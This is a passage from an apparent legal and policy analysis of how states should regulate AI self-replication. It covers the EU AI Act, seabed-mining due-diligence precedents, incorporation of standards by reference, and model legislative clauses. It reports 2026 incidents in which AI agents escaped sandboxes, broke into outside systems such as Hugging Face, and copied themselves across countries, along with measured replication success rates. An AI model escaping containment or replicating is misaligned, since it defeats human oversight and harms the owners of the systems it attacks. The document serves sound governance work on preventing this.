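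The break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere became the AI Act's first test. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that Commission officials were already talking to the two companies on 31 July, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. Euronews reported in October that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents before the AI Office sent them formal requests.

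In *'AI must remain under human direction'*, Constantin (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, as saying that the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. One security question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, which is close to what an inspector concerned about replication would ask.

The investigation has not yet become a formal proceeding. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission also wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected any organisations based in the EU.

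Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, notes that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in as a serious incident. But a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) that OpenAI filed no formal report on a more recently discovered incident, known as RubyGems. The AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company.

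By 6 December, four and a half months had passed since OpenAI's disclosure. That is not unusually slow for a case that could end in a large fine, and the office lacked enforcement powers for the first 12 days.

### How the rules score

| Question | Answer for the EU rules | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Do they act on a step of replication? | Yes, mainly the first | They protect weights and isolate models, but do not check cloud customers or find copies elsewhere |
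| Are they binding? | The Act is, the Code is not | A company can leave the Code but still has to meet Article 55 |
| Are they enforced? | Only just | The AI Office has demanded information but had not opened formal proceedings by 6 December 2026 |
| Are they proportionate? | Mostly | The heaviest duties fall on a few large developers, but small models that can replicate may escape them |

The White House accord would do worse, but four weaknesses in the EU rules still matter for replication.

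A developer must notify the Commission and send its safety report, but can release the model without waiting for an answer. The AI Office can order a withdrawal afterwards, which works for a model that runs on the company's own servers but would come too late for published weights. Early notification gives officials some warning of a large training run, but the Act does not clearly let them stop it. The regime is therefore closer to registration than to the prior authorisation that the International Law Commission's articles call for.

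**Risk tiers that companies set themselves.** Suppose one developer sets its replication tier at a 20% success rate and another at 90%. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 16% of the runs it did not refuse, and Opus 4.6 in 81%. The first developer would need stronger safeguards for a model like Opus 4.6, but the second would not. Both would have to justify their choice, and the AI Office could challenge it, but it would have to argue with each company separately. A common tier for replication would be easier to enforce and fairer to the more careful company.

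**Models used only internally.** The lawyers Constantin cites think the 2026 break-ins fall under the Act's exclusion for research and testing, which IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* describes. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but this phrase refers to deliberate trials outside the laboratory, so it fits an accidental escape poorly.

The Commission has some good counterarguments. Article 55 expressly mentions risks from development, and signatories to the Code are expected to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. Stanciuc reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the Act, also supports the Commission's position. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024)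 explains that a company using a model in its own systems is exempt from the duties if the use is purely internal and nobody's rights are affected, unless the model poses systemic risk.

However, a recital cannot override the articles of a law, and this one concerns models that a company has put into service. The Act defines putting a system into service as supplying it for use in the EU. A model that runs only in a Californian laboratory would probably fall outside that definition, even if it later attacked a server in Paris. The Commission's case is stronger where a company already sells the same model in Europe and an escape reveals a risk that the company's safety report missed.

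The Act applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU, and they must appoint a representative there. "A US address does not put a lab outside the EU regulator's reach", the lawyer Elisabetta Righini told The Next Web. This works for companies that want European customers, but it does little about a developer that stays out of the European market, even though a model that escaped from it could still rent a server in Frankfurt.

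Fear of political retaliation could also make the AI Office hesitate to impose large fines. The Next Web reports that President Trump threatened substantial tariffs after the EU fined Google $1 billion under a different law in July. There is no evidence so far that the AI Office has held back for this reason.

### Can one region set the standard for others?

The AI Act does not bind governments outside the EU, but it could affect how a court judges them, because due diligence depends partly on available techniques and the standards others accept.

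*Pulp Mills* is a useful precedent for treating the Code this way, because the court relied on a European Commission document even though neither country belongs to the EU. The European Court of Human Rights went further in *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey* (2008), relying partly on provisions of the European Social Charter that Turkey had not accepted, because they reflected a common standard among European states.

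CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the Code's safety chapter may indicate which norms will shape global expectations for frontier AI. The fact that US companies have signed the Code gives this some support. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have agreed to keep a register of their weights and sandbox their models, the US government can hardly argue that these measures are impossible or prohibitively expensive. Requiring the same measures in the US would add little to the companies' costs.

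The main objection is that the United States has not accepted the Code, whereas both governments in Pulp Mills accepted the European document. An American company's signature does not bind its government, and the company may have signed only to make it easier to sell in Europe. A regional rule can become customary law, but the International Court of Justice held in 1969 that this requires widespread practice, including by the states whose interests are specially affected. For frontier AI, those states surely include the United States and China.

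In a 2012 dispute over dolphin-safe tuna labels, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body declined to treat a regional agreement's standard as international, because other countries could join the agreement only by invitation. Governments outside the EU might resist the Code as a standard for a similar reason. Experts from many countries could help draft it, but only EU institutions and member states approved it. The tuna ruling interpreted a trade treaty, so it does not decide what due diligence requires.

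OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the Code, which already called for sandboxes, before the 2026 break-ins. This is only weak evidence that the Code's measures don't work, because the AI Office could not yet enforce them. But it does mean a government cannot prove it took reasonable care just by showing that its companies had signed.

The consent objection refutes the claim that other states must copy the EU's rules. It is a much weaker objection to using the Code as evidence of what a careful government could do. Judges could reasonably ask why a state with frontier developers did not require a measure that those developers already promise to take in Europe. The state could have a good answer if it achieves the same result in another way, such as through a different law or a well-run inspection system.

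Some of the Code's measures deserve more weight than others. The case for treating its security measures as generally accepted is the strongest, because they are specific and leading companies have agreed to them. The case for the 10²⁵ threshold is weaker, because California uses a threshold ten times higher and neither one reliably identifies the models that can replicate. Risk tiers that each company chooses for itself are hardly a common standard. The Code offers other governments almost nothing to follow on renting servers or tracking down escaped copies.

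## What a state with little AI industry must do

Most countries have no frontier developer and nothing like the EU's AI Office. The closest guidance on what their duty requires comes from a dispute about deep-sea mining, which began when a very small state feared it had taken on commitments it could not afford.

### Nauru's question

In April 2008, Nauru and Tonga each sponsored a company that wanted to explore the Pacific floor for polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps that contain nickel, copper and cobalt. Nauru is a Pacific island of 21 square kilometres, and its company applied to explore an area about 3,500 times as large. In 2011, Nauru had fewer than 10,000 people and an economy of $34 million a year, according to ASIL's *Advisory Opinion of the Seabed Disputes Chamber*. Tonga had about 100,000 people and an economy of $320 million.

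Neither government could have mined the seabed itself. Poisel notes in *Deep Seabed Mining* that both companies applied as subsidiaries of Nautilus Minerals, a firm listed in Toronto and London.

Nauru then began to worry about liability, arguing that a country liable for damage to the international seabed could lose more than it owned. A country that allows a mine on its own land usually risks only what it already has, such as a forest or a river. Both countries asked to pause their applications in 2009, and in March 2010 Nauru proposed that the International Seabed Authority seek a legal opinion. The Authority's council replaced Nauru's specific questions with three general ones, but the judges still had to decide whether a poor sponsor owed as much as a rich one.

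### The chamber's answer

In February 2011, the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea concluded that poor states sponsoring seabed mining generally have the same responsibilities as rich ones. The Law of the Sea Convention favours developing countries only through specific provisions, such as those reserving areas of the seabed for them, and none of these lowers a sponsor's general responsibilities (paragraph 158).

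The chamber also reasoned, on practical grounds, that if poor countries had lighter duties, companies from rich countries could set up subsidiaries there to avoid strict rules (paragraph 159). The judges feared the spread of sponsoring states "of convenience", like the flags of convenience that shipowners use when they register vessels in countries with lax rules.

An AI developer could similarly avoid needing a training licence by setting up a subsidiary abroad, renting a data centre there and directing the work over the internet, without moving any researchers. Training would still require thousands of chips and a large power supply, so only countries with big data centres could host it.

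The chamber did make some allowance for capability. The mining regulations required sponsors to follow Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, under which states take precautions "according to their capabilities". Precautionary requirements may therefore be stricter for developed countries (paragraph 161). Future rules on a sponsor's direct obligations could also treat developing countries differently, and those countries should receive the help they need, including training. But the chamber made no such allowance for the duty to follow best environmental practices.

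It also judged countries by their scientific knowledge and technical ability in the relevant field, rather than simply by whether they are rich or poor (paragraph 162). For AI, this could give a wealthy oil exporter with nobody able to read an agent's logs a lighter duty than a poorer country with a strong computer science department. The oil exporter's duty should not be much lighter, though, because it could hire the experts.

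The opinion was more reassuring about liability. A sponsor is liable only if it failed in its own duties and this failure caused the damage. If it met its duties and the company cannot pay, the sponsor does not have to make up the difference. The chamber based this on the convention's wording, but obligations of conduct work in much the same way elsewhere. A small country with large data centres therefore has a good financial reason to supervise them properly, to protect itself against a claim it could never pay.

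Lawyers disagree about the equal standard. Poisel reads the opinion as setting the highest standard of diligence for every sponsor, whatever its finances. David Freestone, writing for ASIL, calls the ruling on equality crucial and thinks it does much to prevent states of convenience. Duncan French (2011), in *From the Depths*, objects that the chamber's account of due diligence ignores a country's level of development, which must affect what it can do. He also doubts that mining sponsors are comparable to flags of convenience, although he accepts that different standards would undermine uniform rules.

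Later events partly support the chamber. The Seabed Authority approved both applications in July 2011, and Tonga and Nauru passed seabed mining laws in 2014 and 2015. If they could legislate for such a specialised industry, few governments can claim to be too small to write a law. But rich countries can also offer convenient rules. By 2025, a Canadian firm, The Metals Company, owned both of the sponsored companies. That April it applied for a mining permit from the United States, which has never joined the convention.

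### Authorities that adjust the duty to a state's means

French prefers the International Law Commission's approach in its 2001 commentary on preventing cross-border harm. The Commission treats a country's economic level as one factor in deciding whether it took due care, but not as a reason to release it from the duty. It cites the warning in Principle 11 of the Rio Declaration that some countries' environmental standards may impose unwarranted costs on others, especially developing countries. Even a poorly resourced state must still use the infrastructure it has and monitor hazardous activities on its territory.

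Principle 15 of the declaration offers limited relief because it concerns environmental damage and addresses what states should do when the science is uncertain. If a foreign government gave a poor country the address of a server from which an AI copy was attacking hospitals, the country could not rely on Principle 15 to justify doing nothing, because the danger would no longer be uncertain.

In the Bosnian genocide case, the International Court of Justice (2007) had to decide whether the government in Belgrade had done enough to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica in July 1995. The court held that a state's duty to prevent genocide depends partly on its capacity to influence the people responsible. That capacity varies with the state's distance from the events, the strength of its links with those people and what international law allows it to do. Belgrade had closer political, military and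 financial ties to the Bosnian Serb forces than any other state bound by the Genocide Convention. It claimed to be powerless but could not show that it had tried to prevent the massacre. The court found a breach without requiring proof that Belgrade could have stopped the killing.

Capacity in this sense means leverage, and a poor country can have a lot of it. It can send police to a data centre on its territory or have the power cut, while a rich country on another continent has to ask it to act. The judgment could therefore add to a poor state's duties as easily as reduce them.

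The court also rejected the excuse that a state's best efforts would have failed, partly because several states acting together might have succeeded. This may be the judgment's most useful point for AI replication, because a government that finds one copy out of hundreds might see little point in shutting it down. By the court's reasoning, it should do so anyway, since the copies might disappear if every government did the same.

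The International Court of Justice stressed that it was interpreting only the Genocide Convention, and an AI copy that steals computing time is far less serious than genocide. But the court referred to the same passage in its unanimous climate opinion of July 2025.

The climate opinion comes closest to settling the dispute. The court called a state's capabilities "a key factor" in what due diligence requires, and said the requirements rise as the state develops. If a state lacks the resources to obtain scientific information or act on it, its failure to take preventive measures may not be a breach. However, limited means cannot justify undue delay or a general exemption, and a state should use readily available technology.

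The court quoted a 2024 opinion in which the full law of the sea tribunal said that states with greater capabilities and sufficient resources must do more. The tribunal has moved some way from the position its own chamber took in 2011. Both newer opinions concern the environment, where states have long accepted that rich and poor countries have different responsibilities. One could make a similar argument about AI, since a few countries build nearly all the frontier models, but no AI treaty contains such a principle.

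### Does it matter whether the state invited the danger?

One way to reconcile these authorities is to hold a state to the common standard when it agrees to host a hazardous activity, and to give more weight to its capacity when it did not choose the danger. Nauru would be an example of the first case because it chose to sponsor a mining company. Albania would be an example of the second, since nobody proved that it had laid the Corfu Channel mines, and it owed only a warning.

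This idea is attractive mainly because refusing permission takes very little expertise. A government can bar a frontier laboratory until it is able to supervise it, although no government can keep out a computer worm by refusing permission.

But the idea doesn't fit all the authorities. The International Law Commission takes account of a state's economic level even for factories and other activities the state has authorised. The climate opinion does the same for emissions, many of them from power stations that governments planned and licensed. The 2011 ruling on equality also depended heavily on one convention's wording and on a formal act of sponsorship that AI companies do not need.

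It can also be hard to tell which activities a government has agreed to host. Suppose a country approved a data centre in 2019 to store bank records and run shopping websites. In 2026 the owner fills half of it with accelerators and rents them to a foreign AI developer. This change might need fresh authorisation under Article 6 of the Commission's articles, and the government is supposed to find out whether hazardous activities are taking place on its territory. A ministry with three people for the whole telecoms sector could easily miss the change. A heavily indebted country may also feel unable to refuse a large investor, even if it is legally free to.

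The distinction therefore does not work as a rule, but it is a good reason to be sceptical when a host state says it was too poor to meet its duty. A court could ask what the government might have demanded before it agreed to host, such as fees or a right of entry for inspectors. The Commission expects the operator to pay for the prevention it is responsible for, and the state to pay for its own monitoring.

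An annual fee on accelerators could fund inspectors and still be small for the operator. If a data centre rents out 100,000 accelerators all year at $2 an hour, each earns about $17,500, for a total of about $1.75 billion. A fee of $20 per accelerator would raise $2 million, enough to pay 20 officials $100,000 each, and would take little more than 0.1% of the operator's revenue. A government that could have charged this fee cannot easily claim that it had no money for inspectors.

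### Three invented states

Three imaginary countries illustrate the differences. The laboratory state has two frontier developers. The host state has no developers, but foreign companies own data centres there with 100,000 accelerators. The bystander state has neither, and its most powerful computer is a university cluster with 16 accelerators.

No court has set these minimums. They are what the authorities seem to support when applied to the steps of replication.

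| Measure | Laboratory state | Host state | Bystander state | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Power to examine a dangerous training run before it starts, and to stop it | Permits for large data centres, and the same power over any frontier training there | No licensing system, but officials should look out for plans to build a large data centre | A state can stop training in advance only if it has authority over the developer or the machines |
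| Containment | Binding rules on securing weights, isolating tests and shutting models down | Power to make operators disconnect machines within hours, and a list of essential services that depend on each site | Power to take an individual machine offline | Each state has leverage over different people and equipment |
| Cloud checks | Identity checks on everyone who rents an accelerator | The same | The same, if any company there rents them out | A copy can rent hardware wherever it is for hire |
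| Reporting | Developers report all unauthorised copying to an office staffed day and night | Cloud companies report suspected copies within hours, and officials warn other states | One contact point that can receive and pass on warnings at any hour | A state has to act once it knows of the danger |
| Enforcement | Inspectors with a right to enter laboratories, and penalties that deter large companies | A small inspectorate paid for by fees | Ordinary police and courts, with foreign help if necessary | Supervision should match the danger and the state's means |

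The state where a frontier AI laboratory operates has the heaviest duties, even if it is fairly poor. It can act before a copy exists, and a company with enough money to train frontier models can also pay for its own supervision.

Under the International Law Commission's approach, the host state is responsible for a data centre on its territory even if an American company owns the building and the model belongs to a Japanese customer, because the Commission treats territory as conclusive evidence of jurisdiction. Where several states could claim authority over an activity, the state where it takes place prevails. The Commission makes an exception for a foreign ship passing through territorial waters, for which the flag state is responsible, but this does not cover a data centre, which stays in one place.

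The host's responsibility should not relieve the laboratory state of its own. If a developer in the laboratory state directs a training run in the host's data centre, the laboratory state has power over the staff and the host has power over the machines, and both should use that power.

The host state does not need its own experts to judge whether a model can replicate, because it could ask the developer to show a licence from a country that has them, although relying on foreign rules has its own problems. But its officials need to be able to act at night and at weekends. If a warning arrives at 6 pm on a Friday and nobody reads it until 9 am on Monday, an AI replicating at the pace of the four-country experiment could have made about 70 copies by then.

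The bystander state has no need for a licensing law for frontier training, because nobody there trains frontier models, and drafting one would waste the time of the few lawyers able to do it. This would change if an investor proposed a large data centre. The Commission notes that a state may set up monitoring before it approves an activity, and the government could insist on inspections much more easily before it signs a contract than afterwards.

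A country without frontier developers can also be a victim, as Australia was in June 2026. Being attacked does not by itself create a duty towards other countries, but an attacked server may then be used to attack them.

### Models that anyone can download

Even the bystander state faces some risk, because models can be downloaded. Qwen3.6-27B, the open-weight model that copied itself across four countries, fits on a single data-centre processor, so the university cluster could hold up to 16 copies. A student could download the model and instruct it to spread, or a copy from abroad could break into the cluster. The bystander state could not have prevented this risk by licensing, because the developer released the weights in another country.

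A state with little AI industry would do better to make breaking into computers a crime and keep a list of who owns data-centre processors than to try to block downloads of AI models. The same files are available from many places, and local hospitals and teachers may have good uses for them. Small countries have fewer officials, but they also have much less to monitor. In a country with one cluster, an official could phone the owner, ask who uses it and check that someone installs security updates.

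Before any warning arrives, the bystander state could truthfully say that it did not know about a copy on the university's machines, and the climate opinion would support that defense if the state lacked the means to find out. The state could no longer claim ignorance once a foreign government sent it the machine's address. Disconnecting a computer takes hardly any expertise, and the state could not refuse just because other copies were running elsewhere.

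All this assumes that capable models need expensive processors. If a model that could replicate ran on an ordinary gaming computer, the bystander state might have thousands of possible hosts and no realistic way to list them. The state would then depend mainly on internet providers to notice attacks, and a court should expect less of it.

The state where the developer is based has far more influence over an open-weight model, but loses nearly all of it when the developer publishes the files. That state therefore has a strong reason to test the model thoroughly before release, instead of leaving poorer countries to deal with the copies. Its government might answer that a foreign rival would soon publish something similar. The Bosnian judgment suggests that this excuse should not count for much, but it is more reasonable here than for a government that refuses to disconnect one machine. A ban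 on publication deprives many people of a useful model, so the ban's likely effect matters when a court decides whether it is proportionate.

### Must richer states help?

Richer states probably have no general duty to pay for another country's AI inspectors. Under Article 4 of the International Law Commission's articles, the state where the danger arises and the states likely to suffer from it must cooperate in good faith. The Commission encourages other states to help, but does not require them to.

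Firmer duties to help come from particular treaties. In its climate opinion, the court held that the Paris Agreement legally requires developed countries to fund developing ones, although the agreement sets no amount. The seabed chamber likewise based its remarks about assistance and training on the Law of the Sea Convention. The court also recognised a customary duty to cooperate in protecting the environment, but it left states free to choose how. No AI treaty requires rich countries to fund poorer countries' supervision of AI.

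A laboratory state must nevertheless share some information as part of its own duty to prevent harm. If a model escapes from one of its companies to a server in the bystander state, the laboratory state should send a warning, a technical description of the files and the phone number of someone who can answer questions. This takes little effort, and a government that withheld the description to protect a company's secrets could hardly claim to have used all the means reasonably available to it.

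A poorer state also has to ask for help. Article 4 requires the states concerned to seek assistance from competent international organisations where necessary, though it does not oblige those organisations to respond. No international AI inspectorate exists, but states can use other channels, such as the contact points that each member of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime must keep available at all hours. A state that had neither joined such a network nor asked a neighbour for help would have a weak claim that it was unable to act.

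Small states could also pool their staff. Five island states, for example, could each supply one official for a shared desk that is open day and night. Each government would remain responsible for its own territory and would need someone with the authority to act on a call from the desk.

The most useful help in an emergency may come from a foreign team that can examine the machine remotely, but the team would need permission from the state where the machine is located. That state should therefore decide in advance which official can give permission, and ensure that foreign governments know how to reach that person at any hour.

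## Adopting foreign or international standards by reference

A government with few lawyers and engineers can adopt an AI safety standard by reference instead of writing its own rules. This means that a domestic law names a standard written elsewhere and gives it legal force. Building laws often do this when they require electricians to follow a particular wiring standard. A country that hosts foreign companies' data centres would gain most, because it needs binding rules for those machines but may have nobody who can write them, although someone would still have to enforce them.

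### Fixed and moving references

A fixed reference names one dated version of a standard. For example, a law might require developers to follow the EU's Code of Practice of 10 July 2025, and later changes to the Code would have no effect until the legislature adopted them. A moving reference adopts the standard with any later amendments, so an EU amendment to the Code would automatically change the law in the adopting country.

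The main argument for a moving reference, which follows a standard as it is revised, is that AI standards go out of date quickly. A country with a fixed reference would have to act again to benefit from any revision. The Seabed Disputes Chamber's 2011 opinion, as summarised in the slides *Observations on the interface between the Authority and sponsoring States*, supports staying up to date, since sponsoring states should review their measures so that they meet current standards.

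The main objection is constitutional, because a moving reference gives lawmaking power to outsiders whom local voters cannot remove. *Why Incorporation May Be Unconstitutional* (2013) quotes the law professor Michael Dorf, who writes that incorporation "cedes some measure of political accountability to actors answerable to a different polity". He accepts that the benefits sometimes justify this and that procedural safeguards can help.

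American courts have reached different results on whether a state that adopts another government's standards unlawfully delegates its lawmaking power. In 1983, a federal court struck down a Utah statute because the state legislature could not delegate its duty to make laws to the federal government. But in 2023, an appeals court in Minnesota rejected a similar objection to a state rule that adopted California's vehicle emission standards. A 1996 law requires Utah agencies to give the date, issue or version of any material they incorporate, according to the Utah Office of Administrative Rules' *More on Incorporation by Reference*.

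Congress has also relied on outside rules. The Lacey Act, which Larkin (2015) examines in *The Dynamic Incorporation of Foreign Law*, makes it a crime to trade in wildlife taken in violation of foreign law. Since 1906, American food and drug law has relied partly on standards from a private organisation, the United States Pharmacopeial Convention, although Stark argues in *Is the Incorporation of the United States Pharmacopeia* that this delegation was unconstitutional.

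The objection is weaker when the state adopting a standard has a say in it. Tonga and Nauru have a say in the rules of the International Seabed Authority (ISA) because they are members, but a country outside the EU has no vote on the Code of Practice. If the EU loosened the Code under pressure from companies, a moving reference would loosen that country's law too.

### A model clause

A legislature could combine the two kinds of reference in a clause like this:

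> (1) Anyone who trains, tests or runs a designated AI model on machines in this country must comply with the security measures in the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 10 July 2025, as modified by the Schedule. (2) A later version applies 90 days after the Minister publishes it in the Gazette, unless Parliament rejects it within that time. (3) The Authority may inspect premises and records, order a machine to be disconnected, and fine anyone who fails to comply. It may treat a foreign approval as evidence of compliance.

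The first sentence applies to anyone using machines in the country, so it covers a foreign developer that rents a local data centre. It also expressly covers testing, which the EU's Act may not cover. The Schedule would list the designated models, including any that had made working copies of themselves or of another model in standard tests. The first sentence adopts only the Code's security measures because each company sets its own risk tiers, which a small regulator would struggle to judge.

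The Schedule would also adapt the Code to local conditions. The Code sets out what "Signatories" will do and send to the AI Office, so the Schedule has to replace those terms with the parties the law regulates and the authority they report to. It could also add duties that the Code lacks, such as checking the identity of everyone who rents an accelerator and reporting any suspected copy within hours.

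The second sentence lets domestic law follow revisions to the Code without giving the EU control over it. A revised Code has no domestic effect until a minister publishes it, and Parliament can still refuse it. A minister might forget to act, so the law could require a published decision within six months of each revision.

The third sentence gives someone the power to enforce the standard. Without it, the country would have a good rule but no way to enforce it, which is what the tribunal criticised in the South China Sea case. A full statute would also need definitions, a maximum fine and a right of appeal.

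### How shipping law uses outside standards

The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention requires each state's pollution laws for ships under its flag to have at least the same effect as "generally accepted" international rules. The convention itself contains little about how to build a tanker, and the international rules come mainly from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho (2025) calls such provisions "technical renvoi", because they refer the reader to detailed rules elsewhere. Before the convention entered into force, the National Academies suggested that its most important effect might be to strengthen IMO rules.

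The drafters could rely on existing rules. By 1982, the IMO had adopted most of its main treaties, and it was undisputed that states regarded some of them as generally accepted, according to the IMO's law institute, IMLI (2020). IMLI concludes that parties to the convention must apply IMO rules. Lawyers still disagree about how far this duty binds a state that has not joined the IMO treaty in question.

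Shipping also has a way to update its rules without waiting for every parliament to act. Under the main treaty on safety at sea, most technical amendments take effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. A single state can also object on its own behalf. The 90-day period in the model clause works similarly.

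Tanker spills of more than seven tonnes fell from about 79 a year in the 1970s to about six a year in the 2010s, according to ITOPF, an organisation that advises on oil spills. The rules of reference explain only part of the decline, because better ships and expensive liability claims also helped. Ports also inspect foreign ships and detain dangerous ones, which makes up for some flag states' weak supervision.

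An AI model can reach another country without passing through a port. The nearest equivalent to a port is probably the supply of advanced chips, since the United States already requires some overseas data centres to check their customers as a condition of receiving the chips. AI also lacks the mature, widely accepted technical treaties that shipping had in 1982.

### The seabed mining laws of Tonga and Nauru

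Tonga passed its *Seabed Minerals Act 2014* three years after the seabed chamber's opinion. The Pacific Community, a regional organisation, called it the world's first law to cover both mining in a country's own waters and mining it sponsors in international waters (SPC, 2014). A project run by the organisation with the EU and 15 Pacific countries helped Tonga draft the law. Nauru followed with its *International Seabed Minerals Act 2015*. Laws in Tuvalu and Kiribati share many of Tonga's definitions, so neither country had to draft its law from scratch. Pew Charitable Trusts (2020) later published a template bill for other sponsoring states.

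Both laws define the "Rules of the ISA" as the rules "from time to time in force", which makes this a moving reference that includes later amendments. A sponsored company must obey these rules and can lose its sponsorship if it seriously or persistently breaks them.

The laws also save officials work. An applicant gives the government the same information that it must give the ISA, and officials may treat the ISA's decision to grant a contract as evidence. In Tonga, a company that reports an incident to the ISA must send the government a copy of everything it provides. A host state could do the same for AI with little effort, by requiring any developer that uses its data centres to send it copies of any safety and incident reports the developer files with the EU or California.

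These laws gave both governments powers to demand information, punish violations and end a sponsorship. But Tonga's regulator is the minister, assisted by staff, and must by law promote mining as well as control it. Nine years after the Act, the Deep Sea Mining Campaign (2023) was still urging Tonga, in a legal report, to write comprehensive regulations to implement it. The report also found that Tonga's 2021 agreement with its sponsored company generally favoured the company. The campaign opposes deep-sea mining, so its view of the agreement is not neutral.

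Nauru's 2015 law charged a sponsored company $20,000 a year, which would hardly pay for one specialist, and capped the penalties the regulator could impose at $100,000. It was also expressly based on the assumption that the International Seabed Authority (ISA) would develop its rules and its capacity to enforce them "in an appropriate and timely manner".

Nauru made the same assumption when it replaced the law with its *Nauru Seabed Minerals Authority Act 2024*, which refers to the ISA's regulations for commercial mining. The ISA had not adopted any. Its 2026 annual meeting ended without agreement on them, according to dpa-AFX's *Tiefseebergbau* (2026), so part of Nauru's law still referred to regulations that did not exist.

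Relying on the ISA for enforcement has also been difficult. Both sponsored companies went to the seabed chamber over an ISA inquiry into possible violations by contractors. On 18 July 2026, the chamber let the inquiry continue but ordered procedural safeguards (Hong, *Before Exploitation Begins*, 2026). Two days later, the ISA's council extended the exploration contract of Nauru's company by five years (PINA, 2026). Nobody has established that either company broke the rules, but Nauru would have to investigate for itself to get an answer sooner.

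Nauru later improved its law. The 2024 Act allows regulations with fines of up to $2 million for companies, and the *Nauru Seabed Minerals Authority Regulations 2025* let the regulator commission outside experts to review an application. These regulations came almost ten years after the first Act. A country that adopted an AI standard would need to settle the details much faster, because models became much better at copying themselves in a single year.

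Neither country's law has been fully tested, because the ISA has not yet adopted its rules for commercial mining. The laws are good evidence that a very small state can legislate by reference, but weak evidence that doing so prevents harm.

### Which AI standard to adopt

A state should choose a standard by whether it would make replication harder, and most well-known AI standards would not.

| Standard | Free to read? | What it does about replication |
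|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Yes | Requires developers to assess self-replication and protect model weights |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | No, it costs about 200 Swiss francs | Nothing specific; requires a system for managing AI risks |
| US NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Yes | Calls for ways to deactivate a system that misbehaves, but sets no test for copying |
| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | Yes | Nothing specific; requires governments to have measures for managing AI risks |
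| ETSI EN 304 223 (2026) | Yes | Covers the security of AI systems in general, including what other systems they can access |

Private auditors can certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard from the two main international standards organisations, so it is attractive to a government without inspectors. The auditors check how a company manages AI risks, but the standard sets no minimum for how well a sandbox must work. Anthropic was certified in January 2025, and its models broke into other organisations' systems the following year. The certificate may still have been correct, since meeting the standard does not guarantee that models will stay contained.

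The NIST framework, from the US government's standards institute, is voluntary and describes goals that a company can meet in many ways. It could help a new regulator train its staff, but a court would struggle to tell whether a company had broken it. The Council of Europe convention binds the states that join, but it lets each decide how to deal with private companies. It also largely excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, the stage at which most of the 2026 break-ins happened.

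The newest of the five comes from ETSI, a European standards organisation. It would be useful for smaller companies that run AI systems, because it covers ordinary precautions such as giving a system only the permissions it needs. No international standard from 2026 appears to deal specifically with containing models that can replicate. For now, the Code's security measures, with the additions suggested for the Schedule, are the best choice.

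### Governments that already use outside AI rules

Norway is the clearest example, as its government published a draft bill in June 2025 to make the EU's AI Act part of Norwegian law. Norway is not in the EU, but it adopts many EU laws in return for access to the European market. Amendments to the Act apply in Norway only after a joint committee approves them, so the reference is fixed but regularly updated. Many countries that might want to copy Norway lack its experienced regulators.

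Texas's 2025 AI law uses a moving reference to encourage companies to follow guidance voluntarily. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation and substantially follows the most recent version of NIST's guidance on generative AI, or a similar recognised framework.

California's 2025 law lets its emergency services office accept reports under a federal incident-reporting rule if that rule is at least roughly as strict as California's. In 2023, Singapore and NIST published a comparison of their two AI frameworks so that a company could use much of the same evidence for both. Both arrangements reduce duplicate work without giving a foreign standard the force of law. None of the four governments designed its approach with replication in mind.

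### Problems with borrowed rules

People should be able to read the law without paying for it. Standards organisations often own the copyright in their standards and sell copies to fund their work, so if a government made ISO/IEC 42001 compulsory, companies would have to buy a copy to learn their legal duties. Bremer (2013) discusses working with these organisations to make incorporated standards reasonably available. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice held that the public interest required access to certain technical standards that formed part of EU law. The simplest solution is for governments to adopt a standard that is free to read.

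Foreign or international rules may also require a regulator that the state lacks. If a ministry with three technology officials received the safety reports that developers send to the AI Office, it might acquire the knowledge that triggers the duty to act without understanding the reports. Such a state should therefore start with measures that an ordinary inspector can check, such as a list of devices that hold model weights or a test of whether a network blocks outgoing traffic.

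A state can also give up policy choices without meaning to. Tonga's Act and Nauru's 2015 Act said that the government would not impose extra requirements on a sponsored company unless they were consistent with existing international requirements. A company could have used this provision to challenge a stricter local rule, even though the Law of the Sea Convention allows stricter environmental rules. Nauru's 2024 Act expressly permits them. An AI law should likewise say that the adopted standard is a minimum.

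### Shared regulators and foreign approvals

Countries that cannot afford their own regulator could share one, as some already do for aviation. The Pacific Aviation Safety Office supplies inspectors to several island governments, including Tonga and Nauru, but each government makes its own decisions. The Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority goes further by regulating aviation for six independent states.

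The Caribbean model would suit AI better where several small countries host data centres, because a single authority could inspect every data centre and order a disconnection without waiting for a local official. But a weakness in a shared regulator affects every member. In 2020, the US Federal Aviation Administration found that the Eastern Caribbean authority did not meet international safety standards, which lowered the rating of all six states.

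Recognising foreign approvals would save even more work. Under the main aviation treaty, countries generally accept each other's certificates that an aircraft is safe to fly, as long as the certifying country meets minimum international standards. They can still ground an aircraft if new evidence emerges. After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft two days before the FAA, which had certified it. An AI law should leave regulators the same freedom by treating a foreign approval as evidence, as Tonga and Nauru do with ISA contracts.

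Neither the United States nor the EU issues licences for frontier models, so there is little for a host state to recognise so far. It could still require developers to submit their outside audits under the White House accord and their EU safety reports before using its data centres. It would then need people with the expertise to evaluate these documents, perhaps through a shared regulator.
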